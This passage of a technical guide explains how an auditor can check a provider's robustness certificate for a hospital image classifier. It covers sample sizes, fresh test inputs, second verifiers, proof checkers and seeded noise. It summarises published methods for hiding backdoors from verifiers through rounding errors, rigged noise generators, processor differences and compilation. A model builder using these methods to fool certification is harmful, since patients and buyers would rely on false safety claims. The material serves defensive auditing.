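2. The auditor draws inputs at random from the population the model will serve, independently of the model and its training data.
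3. The provider or the auditor runs the verifier on the committed model at each input. If the model is secret, the provider proves the result in zero knowledge.
4. The auditor counts the certified inputs, compares the total with the pass mark, and retires the inputs.

For accuracy audits, Luck and colleagues prove how much such a test guarantees. Let $t$ be the highest acceptable error rate, $\delta$ a tolerance and $n$ the number of inputs. The auditor accepts if the measured error rate is at most $t + \delta$. A model whose true error rate is at most $t$ then passes, and a model whose true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$ fails, each with a probability of a wrong verdict of at most

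$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 inputs and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.0007. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many inputs.

The formula is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. It applies here only if the model was fixed before the test inputs were drawn, because otherwise the trials are not independent. A provider that chooses the model afterwards can search for one whose measured error rate is far below its true one.

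The theorem requires a binding commitment, a sound proof system, and inputs drawn independently from the right population. To show that the provider's secrets stay safe, Luck and colleagues also assume that the auditor follows the protocol, though they say a stronger proof system would remove this condition. The protocol does not stop the attack on differential privacy, because the provider still supplies the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record to prevent duplicates, but leave the details to future work.

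They work out the numbers for accuracy and for one measure of fairness. The accuracy calculation also works for robustness, because it needs only a yes-or-no result for each input. Replacing "the answer is wrong" with "the verifier does not certify this input" turns the error rate into the share of the population that the verifier fails to certify.

### How many inputs the hospital needs

The simplest case is a test without failures. If the verifier fails on at least 1% of the population, the chance of 300 successes in a row is at most

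$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If all 300 fresh inputs pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if all $n$ inputs pass, the upper bound on the failure rate at this confidence level is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 inputs, all of them passing.

The hospital's provider claims only 94%, so some failures are to be expected. If the claim is true, the verifier should certify about 282 of 300 fresh images, with a standard deviation of

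$$\sqrt{300 \times 0.94 \times 0.06} \approx 4.1.$$

Suppose it certifies 275, or 91.7%. A model with a true rate of 94% would score this low or lower about 6% of the time, so the result is ambiguous. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to just over 94%. The provider's figure also has sampling error because it comes from only 1,000 images, which makes the shortfall even less conclusive.

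The auditor can resolve the question with a second, larger sample, planned in advance and judged separately from the first. If the verifier certified 825 of 900 new images, the rate would again be 91.7%, but the result would be about three standard deviations below the claim. The auditor should not keep adding images until the result looks right, because random variation will eventually produce almost any verdict near the borderline.

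A result of 210 out of 300 is enough to show, without a second draw, that the claim is false for the hospital's images. It is more than 17 standard deviations below the expected score for a model with a true rate of 94%, and such a model would score this low less than once in $10^{35}$ audits.

That does not yet prove dishonesty, because the hospital's scanner may produce different colours from the one used for the published images, and an honest model may be less robust on those colours. The hospital should not rely on the 94% in either case, but the auditor could look for the cause by testing the model on 300 fresh images from the provider's original source. If the model does well on these, the provider's test images were probably unlike the hospital's. If it also does badly on these, the published images were special in some way, and the provider has to explain how and when it chose them.

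These samples are much smaller than the 10,000 inputs in the example by Luck and colleagues. Their example needs more inputs because they wanted a wrong verdict less than once in 1,000 audits and used Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, a true rate of about 50%. Results vary less when the true rate is near 94%, so measuring it to within 2 points with the same confidence takes roughly 1,500 to 2,000 inputs.

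The failure rate for each class has to be estimated from inputs in that class. If 30% of the 300 images show tumours, only 90 inputs test the class the hospital cares about most. Even if all 90 passed, the failure rate for tumours could still be as high as about 3.3%.

### Why the inputs cannot be used again

The provider usually sees the inputs during the audit. If the auditor reuses them for the next version of the model, the provider knows the audit set in advance, and the original problem returns. At 300 images per audit, auditing a model that is updated every month would take 3,600 fresh images a year.

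Reusing test records can mislead even if nobody intends to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records. Each record had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. From the numbers that were related to the label in the same direction in both sets, the analyst kept the 500 that seemed to predict it best in the training records and combined them into a classifier. The classifier was more than 63% accurate on the same test records.

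In practice, the damage from ordinary reuse is often small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes a study in which researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after years of heavy use of the old ones. Accuracy generally dropped on the new sets, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and the study found little or no overfitting from reuse. This is reassuring about researchers who want their models to work, but it is weak evidence about a provider trying to pass an audit with a model that doesn't work.

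Dwork and colleagues also devised a way to reuse a test set safely. If the results on the training and test records agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, and otherwise gets a figure with random noise added. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter method that reveals only whether the analyst's hypothesis passed. Either method could protect an audit set if the auditor had a copy of the model and ran all the tests in private, but not if the provider sees the inputs, as it does when it hosts the model or writes the proofs.

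Repeated attempts are a risk even if every audit uses fresh inputs. A bad model with a 5% chance of passing one audit has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. The auditor therefore has to limit the number of attempts and record the failures along with the pass.

### Hiding which inputs count

Godinot and colleagues hide the audit set inside a larger list of candidate inputs, instead of keeping all the inputs secret until the audit. The provider records its model's answers for every candidate. The auditor then looks up a random selection of those answers with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which ones the auditor reads.

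They target a provider that leaves its model alone and falsifies some of its answers during a fairness audit. If the provider knows the audit set of 400 people, half from each group, it can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) likewise observes that manipulation is easier for a provider that knows all the questions before answering any. If the provider does not know which candidates count, it has to falsify many more answers, and the auditor is more likely to catch one. In the experiments, hiding the audit set often roughly doubled the chance of detection. However, to detect a false answer, the auditor must already know some of the model's real answers, for example from queries it made as an ordinary customer.

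Even when the selection is hidden, the provider must commit to the model before receiving the 2,000 candidates. Otherwise, it can tune the model to all of them.

### Who can supply fresh inputs

The hospital is well placed to supply the inputs. Slides that it scans after the provider has committed to a model cannot have influenced that model, and they come from the same scanners and patient population that the model will be used with. Older slides are less safe if the hospital sent some to the provider during a trial. Public collections are unsuitable because the provider can obtain them.

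The auditor can test local robustness without labels, but needs a pathologist to diagnose each slide before measuring certified accuracy. The hospital also needs permission to show patients' images to the provider, or a way to run the test without showing them. Luck and colleagues mention secure multiparty computation as one way to keep the audit inputs hidden. It lets two parties compute a result together while each keeps its data private. They also suggest auditing continuously on users' queries.

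The calculations above assume independent inputs. Image patches from the same slide tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 patches cut from ten patients' slides contain much less information than 300 from different patients. The auditor should take one image per patient, chosen at random from all recent cases.

The provider also has a legitimate worry, because a buyer who wants to get out of a contract could pick unusually difficult images. In the scheme by Godinot and colleagues, either side may propose a list of candidate images, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until the list is representative. The auditor then draws the test images from the list at random, so neither side chooses them. However, the provider should not be able to remove images from the list after testing its model on them.

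Even a fair sample will probably miss a rare backdoor trigger. A pattern that appears in one image in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300.

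## Re-running the verification with a checker the provider did not choose

A sound verifier can catch a trigger that a sample of 300 images would miss. If some change within the radius sets off a backdoor and changes the model's answer, the model is not locally robust at that image, so a sound verifier will not return "true". An auditor with access to the weights can run such a verifier instead of relying on the provider's output.

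Even repeating the provider's own run would expose invented results, a different model, or undisclosed settings. It would not expose an error in the verifier, because the same program would repeat the mistake. The auditor should also write the file that defines the claim, since a file from the provider might contain a smaller radius than the one in the certificate.

Switching to another verifier is fairly easy because the entrants in VNN-COMP, the annual competition, all read the network in ONNX format and the claim in VNN-LIB format. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A second version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar.

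The hospital has fewer verifiers to choose from because its certificate uses the $\ell_2$ norm. Many complete verifiers describe the permitted changes with linear constraints, which can describe the box-shaped region of an $\ell_\infty$ radius but not the round region of an $\ell_2$ radius. The auditor could test a box that fits inside the round region, which allows each number to change by about 0.009. A counterexample in that box would refute the certificate, but a proof would confirm only a small part of it. A box that contains the whole region allows each number to change by 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model could be robust on images from two different classes. To confirm the certificate, the auditor needs a verifier that handles the $\ell_2$ norm directly or, if the provider used smoothing, noisy copies that the auditor generates itself.

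### Rounding errors that hid a backdoor

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. In the common double-precision format, which keeps about 16 digits, calculating $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ from left to right gives 0 because the first step rounds away the 2020, while $10^{20} - 10^{20} + 2020$ gives 2020.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that a dishonest provider could exploit this. They studied MIPVerify, a complete verifier built around a general-purpose solver. MIPVerify assumes that the order of additions does not matter, which is true in exact arithmetic. They designed a network in which the order did matter, so that the solver and the running network reached opposite results.

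They built the design into a classifier for handwritten digits that its makers had trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1. Brightening one corner pixel by slightly more than 0.05 switched on a backdoor that moved every answer to the next digit. That change is well within the 0.1 limit, so an attacker could cause an error on every test image, and MIPVerify should have reported 100%. It reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the backdoor. A certificate from this run would have stated a certified accuracy of about 96% when the true figure was zero.

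Changing the solver would probably not have helped. On smaller test networks, MIPVerify gave the same wrong verdict with two commercial solvers and an open-source one. An auditor inspecting the weights would easily have noticed the plain design, but the researchers showed that a provider could disguise it with some effort.

One proposed defence is to change every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. A change of at most one part in a billion left the original classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and its verified error at 4.38%. In the network with the backdoor, it upset the balance on which the deception depended. The backdoor stopped working in about half of the altered copies, and in the rest it still worked but the verifier could detect it. In one of these working copies, MIPVerify exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. Larger random changes, of up to one part in a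 thousand, reduced the detection rate to about 76%.

An auditor who tests a single altered copy may therefore find nothing wrong because the backdoor is off in that copy. With ten independent copies, the chance that it is off in all of them is about 1 in 1,000. The hospital could also put the altered copy into service, and then it would not matter if the change had disabled the backdoor. Zombori and colleagues offer this defence only against their own design and expect that other numerical attacks are possible. In 2025, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them, which supports that view.

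### False verdicts on an honest network

Rounding can also produce a false certificate for a network that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained ordinary robust classifiers and darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. The remaining margin was so small that rounding errors could change the answer. They tried 64 images with five common ways of running the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image within the certified radius that received a different answer.

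These errors matter less to the hospital than the hidden backdoor. Randomly drawn images will seldom lie so close to the limit, and for an ordinary network the true radius is probably only slightly smaller than the certified one. A provider that picks its own test images could look for these borderline cases, but it would gain little.

A verifier with looser bounds has some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still mislead it when they designed the network as well as the images. To save time, CROWN merges some layers into a single calculation, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but rounds differently from a network that runs one layer at a time. They designed a network around this difference and found false certificates for all five ways of running it.

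One tempting fix is to verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this, because a provider can design a network that magnifies a rounding error to any size. They discuss three better remedies:

- The verifier could use exact arithmetic. This is likely to be too slow, and the result would apply only to a network that also computes exactly when in use.
- The verifier could round every bound in the safe direction. If it kept two decimals, it would record a lower bound of 0.456 as 0.45, never as 0.46. This is more practical, but the bounds have to allow for the rounding of the particular software that runs the network.
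- The provider could build the network from coarse steps. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error never exceeds 0.001, then rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. Researchers know less about how to make such networks robust.

Some verifiers are supposed to round safely. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, which came third that year, in which its developers say it remains sound under floating-point rounding. The program is closed-source, so a buyer cannot easily check this. When Zombori and colleagues tested RefinePoly, which builds on a method for which a similar claim is made, it wrongly certified 33 images.

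### What competitions show about wrong verdicts

The VNN-COMP contests are the main public record of how verifiers perform. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* notes that they revealed errors in several tools, including cases where a tool returned a proof even though a counterexample existed. Jia and Rinard mention earlier reports that the verifiers MIPVerify and Reluplex occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks.

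The 150-point penalty discourages wrong answers but does not demand certainty. Since a right answer earns 10 points, a tool that is right with probability $p$ does better to answer than to return "unknown" whenever

$$10p > 150(1 - p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 94%. A tool could therefore do well in the contest with an error rate that no buyer of a safety certificate would accept.

The record also depends on which counterexamples the organisers accept. Earlier contests allowed small violations of the stated conditions, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Since 2026, a counterexample has to meet the conditions exactly to count against a tool that returned a proof. One whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points for the tool that found it but doesn't affect the other tool's score. This scores the tools more fairly, but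 a false proof can go unrecorded if its only counterexamples lie very close to the boundary.

A verifier's clean record in the contest is even weaker evidence that it will be right about a network built to mislead. The contest networks come from people who want to compare verifiers, and an ordinary network would rarely contain the kind of design that Zombori and colleagues used.

The auditor should also record which mode a tool ran in. NNV, another entrant in 2025, has an option for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a certificate marked "verified with NNV" could refer to a proof or a statistical estimate.

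### Second verifiers and searches for counterexamples

Zombori and colleagues also briefly tried four other verifiers, without tuning them. ReluVal correctly rejected a small test network but could not process the digit classifier. The other three all gave some false verdicts on the classifier with the backdoor.

| Verifier | Images tested | Wrongly certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
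| nnenum | 980 | 180 | 800 |
| RefinePoly | 980 | 33 | 947 |

An auditor who picked Neurify as a second opinion would have confirmed the provider's false claim on every image, though the researchers suspect that a programming fault contributed to this result. RefinePoly would have raised suspicion, because it certified 928 images for the original classifier but only 33 for the supposedly equivalent one. An "undecided" result does not refute a claim, but a large gap between two verifiers' results is a good reason to investigate.

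The second verifier should use a different method from the first, because tools with different names may share a component. Several of the leading entrants in 2025 and 2026, for example, used the same commercial solver, Gurobi. Some tools also check their own calculations. ACT, an entrant in 2026, runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has calculated, since a single result outside them reveals a fault.

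Searching for counterexamples takes less computation than a second proof. When the researchers ran two standard attack programs on the classifier with the backdoor, one succeeded on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. Either result would have disproved the reported 4.38%. The researchers then made the trigger more specific, and both programs succeeded on less than 3% of the images, as they had on the original classifier. An auditor should therefore run a search early, because a single confirmed counterexample disproves the claim of robustness for that image, but should not be reassured by a search that finds nothing.

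### Proofs that a small program can check

An auditor can avoid trusting the verifier by requiring it to output a proof along with its result. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms each step of the proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are too complex to be proved correct directly, while a checker can be simple enough.

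A small example shows what such a proof contains. Let a network have one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the margin

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x + 0.1.$$

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $0 - 1 + 0.1 = -0.9$, which is too low for a certificate, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at least 0, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the margin is exactly 0.1. If $x$ is negative, ReLU returns 0 and the margin is $0.1 - x$, which is more than 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the answer never changes.

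The proof lists the two cases and gives a reason for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possible input and that a margin of zero or less is impossible in both. For a real network, the verifier may need thousands of cases, and most of its work goes into choosing good splits, which the checker does not have to repeat.

Marabou, a complete verifier, can produce such proofs. For each case, it supplies a set of multipliers. The checker multiplies the constraints by them and adds the results, which must give a contradiction, such as "0 is at least 0.1". *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that checking needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding. If a rounding error leads Marabou to a false verdict, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

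*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, introduces a proof format that works with several verifiers. The proof lists only the cases, and the checker solves each one again. The checker has about 800 lines of code, while a leading verifier has about 20,000. In a test on 400 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, the checker and the verifier NeuralSAT completed 363, compared with 70 for Marabou and its checker. Part of that gap comes from the verifiers, so a fairer comparison uses the 54 problems that Marabou had already solved. On these, the slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's.

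However, the faster checker may be the weaker choice against a dishonest provider, because it passes each case to Gurobi and relies on Gurobi's answer being correct. Gurobi is one of the three solvers that gave wrong verdicts in Zombori and colleagues' experiments, so a network designed to exploit rounding might get past both the verifier and the checker. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests using several solvers as a safeguard, but Zombori and colleagues misled all three with the same design. Marabou's multipliers avoid this weakness because the checker does the arithmetic itself.

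Proofs of robustness can also be very long. A counterexample is a single input, but nobody knows a way to keep every proof of robustness short, and finding one would settle a famous open question in computer science. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that writing proofs takes a lot of memory and forces some verifiers to turn off features that speed them up. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that its best method made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30–88%.

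The provider can do most of this work. It knows its own model, can use any verifier, and has to hand over a proof that passes the checker. The auditor only needs to run the checker on that proof, using the network file that matches the provider's commitment. But even an honest provider may be unable to supply a proof. The checker from Duong and colleagues did not yet support residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, so a missing proof may be due to the software's limits.

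### Checkers and certifiers with their own proofs

A checker of a few hundred lines can still contain a mistake. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote Marabou's checker in a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and used the prover to show that the checker is correct.

The checker's settings still matter. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), had faster modes, including some that accepted parts of a proof without checking them. A provider could truthfully say that its proof had passed such a checker without saying which mode it used. The auditor, not the provider, should therefore run the checker, with every step switched on.

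Tobler et al. took a more direct route and proved that their certifier itself is correct, so the buyer does not need a separate proof for each image. With either approach, the buyer has to trust the theorem prover, and somebody has to read the formal statement to check that it describes the right property, including the norm and radius the hospital needs.

### Manipulated noise in randomized smoothing

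Smoothing certificates depend on random numbers rather than a solver. If the noise is weaker than stated, or skewed instead of Gaussian, the network's predictions may agree more often than they should, which makes the certified radius too large.

Suppose the hospital's provider used a noise level of 0.5, and the winning class would get 80% of the votes under genuine noise. The radius is then

$$R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.80) \approx 0.42.$$

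If manipulated noise raises the share to 99%, the radius comes out at 1.16, as in the first smoothing example.

For example, suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies 0.42 from the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 crosses it 20% of the time. If the provider uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 instead, only 1% of the noisy copies cross, so the provider records that 99% keep the image's class, but still enters 0.5 in the formula. The resulting certificate states that no change up to 1.16 will alter the answer, although a change slightly larger than 0.42 can.

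Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that such manipulation can be hard to notice. They altered the random number generator in a widely used software library and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with a noise level of 0.25. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but in the strongest version of the manipulation the certified radius more than doubled on 18% of the images they compared, and on one it grew 81-fold. The largest possible radius with the 10,000 noisy copies they used was about 0.8, so that image's radius under genuine noise must have been 0.01 or less. The doubled radii are more worrying because, in earlier results by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, an attacker who could change an image by up to twice its certified radius succeeded about half the time.

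Dahiya and colleagues then tried to detect the manipulation with standard tests. Of the 15 tests for random number generators published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, three caught every altered generator when given a million bits. But for the two subtlest versions, these tests became reliable only above about 100,000 bits, and the recommended minimum is 100. One of these versions, which more than doubled the radius on 4% of the images, also passed a common test for Gaussian noise on 5,000 samples. The researchers call for official tests of the noise itself, using about 100,000 samples and several methods. Even so, no single test caught every manipulation reliably, and one rejected a sound generator.

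Better tests would not be enough for a buyer who distrusts the provider, because the provider could submit a sound generator for testing and certify the model with another. The auditor can avoid the problem by making the noise itself:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor picks a seed, the starting number from which a generator calculates all the others.
3. The auditor generates the noise on its own machine, with software from a source unconnected to the provider, and runs the committed model on the noisy copies.
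4. The auditor publishes the seed and the code, so that the provider or a regulator can repeat the calculation.

As with the audit set, the order matters because a provider that knew the seed beforehand could tune the model to those particular noisy copies. The provider might also worry that the auditor will try many seeds and keep the least favourable. To prevent this, each side can commit to a secret number before either reveals its own, and they can then combine the two numbers into the seed. Neither side can steer the result if at least one of them chose its number at random.

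An auditor can detect a large fraud quickly. In the example, the auditor should see about 80 votes out of 100 for the winning class, give or take 4, but the provider reported 99%. Computing full certificates takes longer because the 300 fresh images, at 100,000 copies each, need 30 million runs. That takes about 50 minutes on a machine that can process 10,000 small images per second.

This works only if the auditor runs the model. Dahiya and colleagues point out that if a buyer adds noise to an image and sends it to a provider's server, the provider can replace that noise with its own.

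### Comparing the options

No option is best on both cost and trust, so the auditor will usually want to combine several.

| Check | Cost to the auditor | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Run the provider's verifier again | About the same computing as the original run | The verifier and its solver |
| Run a different verifier | A second full run and some setting up | That the two do not share the same error |
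| Search for counterexamples | Low | Nothing if the search finds one; if it fails, it proves little |
| Check a proof with the checker by Duong and colleagues | Moderate, with a limited range of networks | The checker and Gurobi |
| Check a Marabou proof with the verified checker | High for large networks | The theorem prover and the formal statement |
| Use a formally verified certifier | Depends on finding one that suits the model | The theorem prover and the formal statement |
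| Repeat a smoothing certificate with fresh noise | Up to 100,000 runs per image | The auditor's own generator and the code that shapes the noise |

If the hospital's certificate comes from smoothing, the auditor should start with 100 noisy copies of each image and run the full number only if the results are close to the provider's. If the certificate is a mathematical proof, the auditor should first search for counterexamples, then run a second verifier on all 300 images. Where the two verifiers disagree, the auditor can ask the provider for a proof that an independent checker accepts. This limits the most computationally demanding work to a few images, and the provider does most of it.

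## Checking the hardware and software on which the model will run

The checks so far show what the network in the provider's file does, but the hospital's answers will come from a program running on a particular machine. Before the network runs, software converts the file to another format and a compiler rearranges the calculations to make them faster. The processor then rounds after almost every step. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that each conversion can alter the network slightly, so the network that runs may differ from the one whose properties were proved. An honest provider can cause such a mismatch by accident, while a dishonest one can build a model that behaves well on the hardware and software the auditor is likely to use and badly on the hospital's.

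### Theoretical and practical soundness

Most neural networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), this format can represent only even numbers. Consider the sum

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}.$$

In single precision, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ evaluates to 0, because the machine rounds $2^{24} + 1$ down to $2^{24}$. In double precision it evaluates to 1. The order of the additions matters too. In double precision, adding $2^{53} + 1 + 1$ from left to right loses both ones and gives $2^{53}$, while adding the two ones first gives $2^{53} + 2$. If a model's answer depends on a sum like these, the model can behave differently on different machines.

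Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, even though the verifier has to round. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output of the deployed program, including on hardware that does not always add numbers in the same order. The hospital needs practical soundness, but a proof usually establishes only theoretical soundness.

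They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be sound in theory but not in practice, and the two sums show why. Even if an interval verifier rounds every bound in the safe direction, its double-precision interval for the first sum contains only 1. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but it excludes the 0 that a single-precision machine returns. In single precision, the interval would run from 0 to 2 and contain both results. Computing the proof in higher precision can therefore exclude the machine's actual result, because the bounds tighten around the exact answer.

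Matching the precision is not enough either, because the order of addition can also change the result. In the February slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2026) works out the intervals for the second sum. If the verifier adds the two ones first, the interval contains only $2^{53} + 2$, and a machine that adds from left to right returns a number outside it.

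An interval verifier would cover the deployed result if it used the same precision and the same order for every sum. But the order depends on the processor and the software, and on some systems it can change between runs. Trying every order is impractical, because even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and each first-layer unit in a fully connected network for the hospital's images adds 3,072 products.

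Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this gap by misbehaving only in particular environments, typically ones that differ from the verifier's. The researchers claim that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of fails to guarantee the safety of a deployed network. A second verifier helps little if it makes the same assumption about the machine as the first. But the researchers designed these networks to mislead, so their results don't show how often ordinary certificates fail.

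### Certifiers that allow for rounding in use

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides some evidence on ordinary networks. The experiments used the certifier that Tobler et al. had proved correct under the assumption that the network runs in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray searched within the certified radius of each certified test image for another image that the single-precision network classified differently, and found none.

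Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors about a millionfold. The altered network for handwritten digits was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search now showed that 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them, and it may have missed others. Rounding is thus unlikely to matter much for a single-precision model from an honest provider, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish such a model from a rigged one.

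Murray's remedy is to add an allowance for rounding. The original certifier calculates a number $L$, the most that the margin can change for each unit of change in the input, and certifies an image if the margin is greater than $L\varepsilon$. The new one requires

$$\hat{m}(x) > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $\hat{m}(x)$ is the margin that the machine actually computed. $E$ is an upper limit on the rounding error at $x$ plus the rounding error at any other input within the radius. The limit holds for any order of additions within a unit's sum. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks.

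Allowing for rounding lowers certified accuracy only slightly on easy tasks, such as from 95.4% to 95.2% on the digits. On CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size as the hospital's, it fell from 36.0% to 17.0% at a radius of 0.141. Running the model a second time in double precision, to measure some of the error instead of assuming the worst, raised it to 27.5%. Each image takes milliseconds on a laptop. However, the method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and Murray tested it only on fairly small, fully connected networks. It does not yet cover merged operations or calculations specific to one type of processor, and the program has not been formally proved correct. ERAN, an older tool that allows for rounding, certified almost nothing in its single-precision mode on four of the five networks Murray compared.

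In the February slides, Szász also announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and claimed that only they can bound the errors behind these hidden behaviours. A paper was then in preparation, but no paper or independent test seems to have appeared by late 2026, so a buyer should not yet accept a certificate that depends on either verifier alone. Murray's certifier might handle the same networks, but Murray did not test it on them.

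Another approach is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network, which can catch errors that do not appear in the formulas. For example, the function $x/(|x| + 1)$ should never fall as $x$ rises, but in single precision, raising $x$ from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so the hospital cannot yet use this approach.

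### Models that react to the processor

Two processors of different types can return slightly different results when they run the same code. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. One Nvidia graphics processor returned about 0.99999994 and a newer one 0.99999905. The paper then shows that a provider could use such differences to make a model misclassify a chosen image on one processor and classify it correctly on another.

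They tried this with three standard ImageNet classifiers on five Nvidia processors, making 100 attempts for each pair of processors. More than 90% of the attempts succeeded, except on one pair that gave identical results for one of the classifiers. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. Making the error appear on only one of the five processors was harder, with success rates of 64% to 99%. Targeting several images at once was also harder, and the method stopped being effective beyond about four images.

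A robustness certificate gives some protection against this attack, which leaves the chosen image almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. A sound verifier would not certify that image at any useful radius, but a random audit is very unlikely to include it. The attacker also has to know the image in advance, so the attack is a serious risk if a customer can submit a prepared image, such as a photograph for an insurance claim, but a smaller risk for slides that the hospital scans itself.

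Möller and colleagues tested four defences:

- Small random changes to the input left the backdoor working at first, but it failed quickly once they exceeded about 1,000 times the smallest step that the number format allows. For a typical pixel value, that is still far less than one of the 255 steps.
- Changing the batch size, the number of images processed together, sometimes stopped the backdoor and sometimes had no effect.
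- Running part of the calculation in lower precision reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%.
- Training the model briefly on clean data was the most effective. One training step reduced the success rate to 6% or less, and three steps to below 1%.

Extra training changes the weights, so the buyer's old certificate no longer applies and the model no longer matches the provider's commitment. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem, and its noise is far larger than the changes that defeated the backdoor. But it might not stop a model that reacts to the machine it runs on, whatever the input, as the networks by Szász and colleagues can.

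### Models that change when compiled

A compiler turns a network into a faster program for a particular processor, often by merging steps. It might replace "add 0.3, then subtract 0.1" with "add 0.2", which is the same in exact arithmetic but can round differently. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, first measured the effect on three ordinary image classifiers. Three widely used compilers changed the outputs by at most about one part in a million and never changed the predicted class on the 100 test images.

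They then built models with a backdoor that only worked after compilation. Before compilation, a small pattern in the corner of an image had no more effect than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the pattern made each of the six models tested assign at least 96% of images to the attacker's chosen class. The compilers were unmodified official versions. An auditor would therefore be wrong to assume that compiling a model leaves its behaviour unchanged.

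Comparing the two versions on ordinary images would not have exposed the backdoor, because they agreed on at least 99.9% of images without the pattern. A local robustness certificate for the compiled version might not cover the backdoor either. An 8 by 8 pixel pattern in a colour image contains 192 numbers, and changing each by 0.1 gives a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.4, well beyond the hospital's radius of 0.5.

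Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular public models and, for 31 of them, found inputs whose class changed after compilation. The result is less alarming because they deliberately looked for inputs on which the model's top two classes were nearly tied, and a sound verifier would not certify such inputs at a useful radius.

### Models that change when compressed

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32, to save memory and time. This changes the model much more than compiling does. In the toy network from the start, the margin was $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the certificate at $(1, 1)$ held out to a radius of 0.2. If the quantized format only allows multiples of 1.5, the weights 2 and 1 both become 1.5. The margin at $(1, 1)$ then drops from 1 to 0, so the certificate no longer holds even when the input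 is unchanged.

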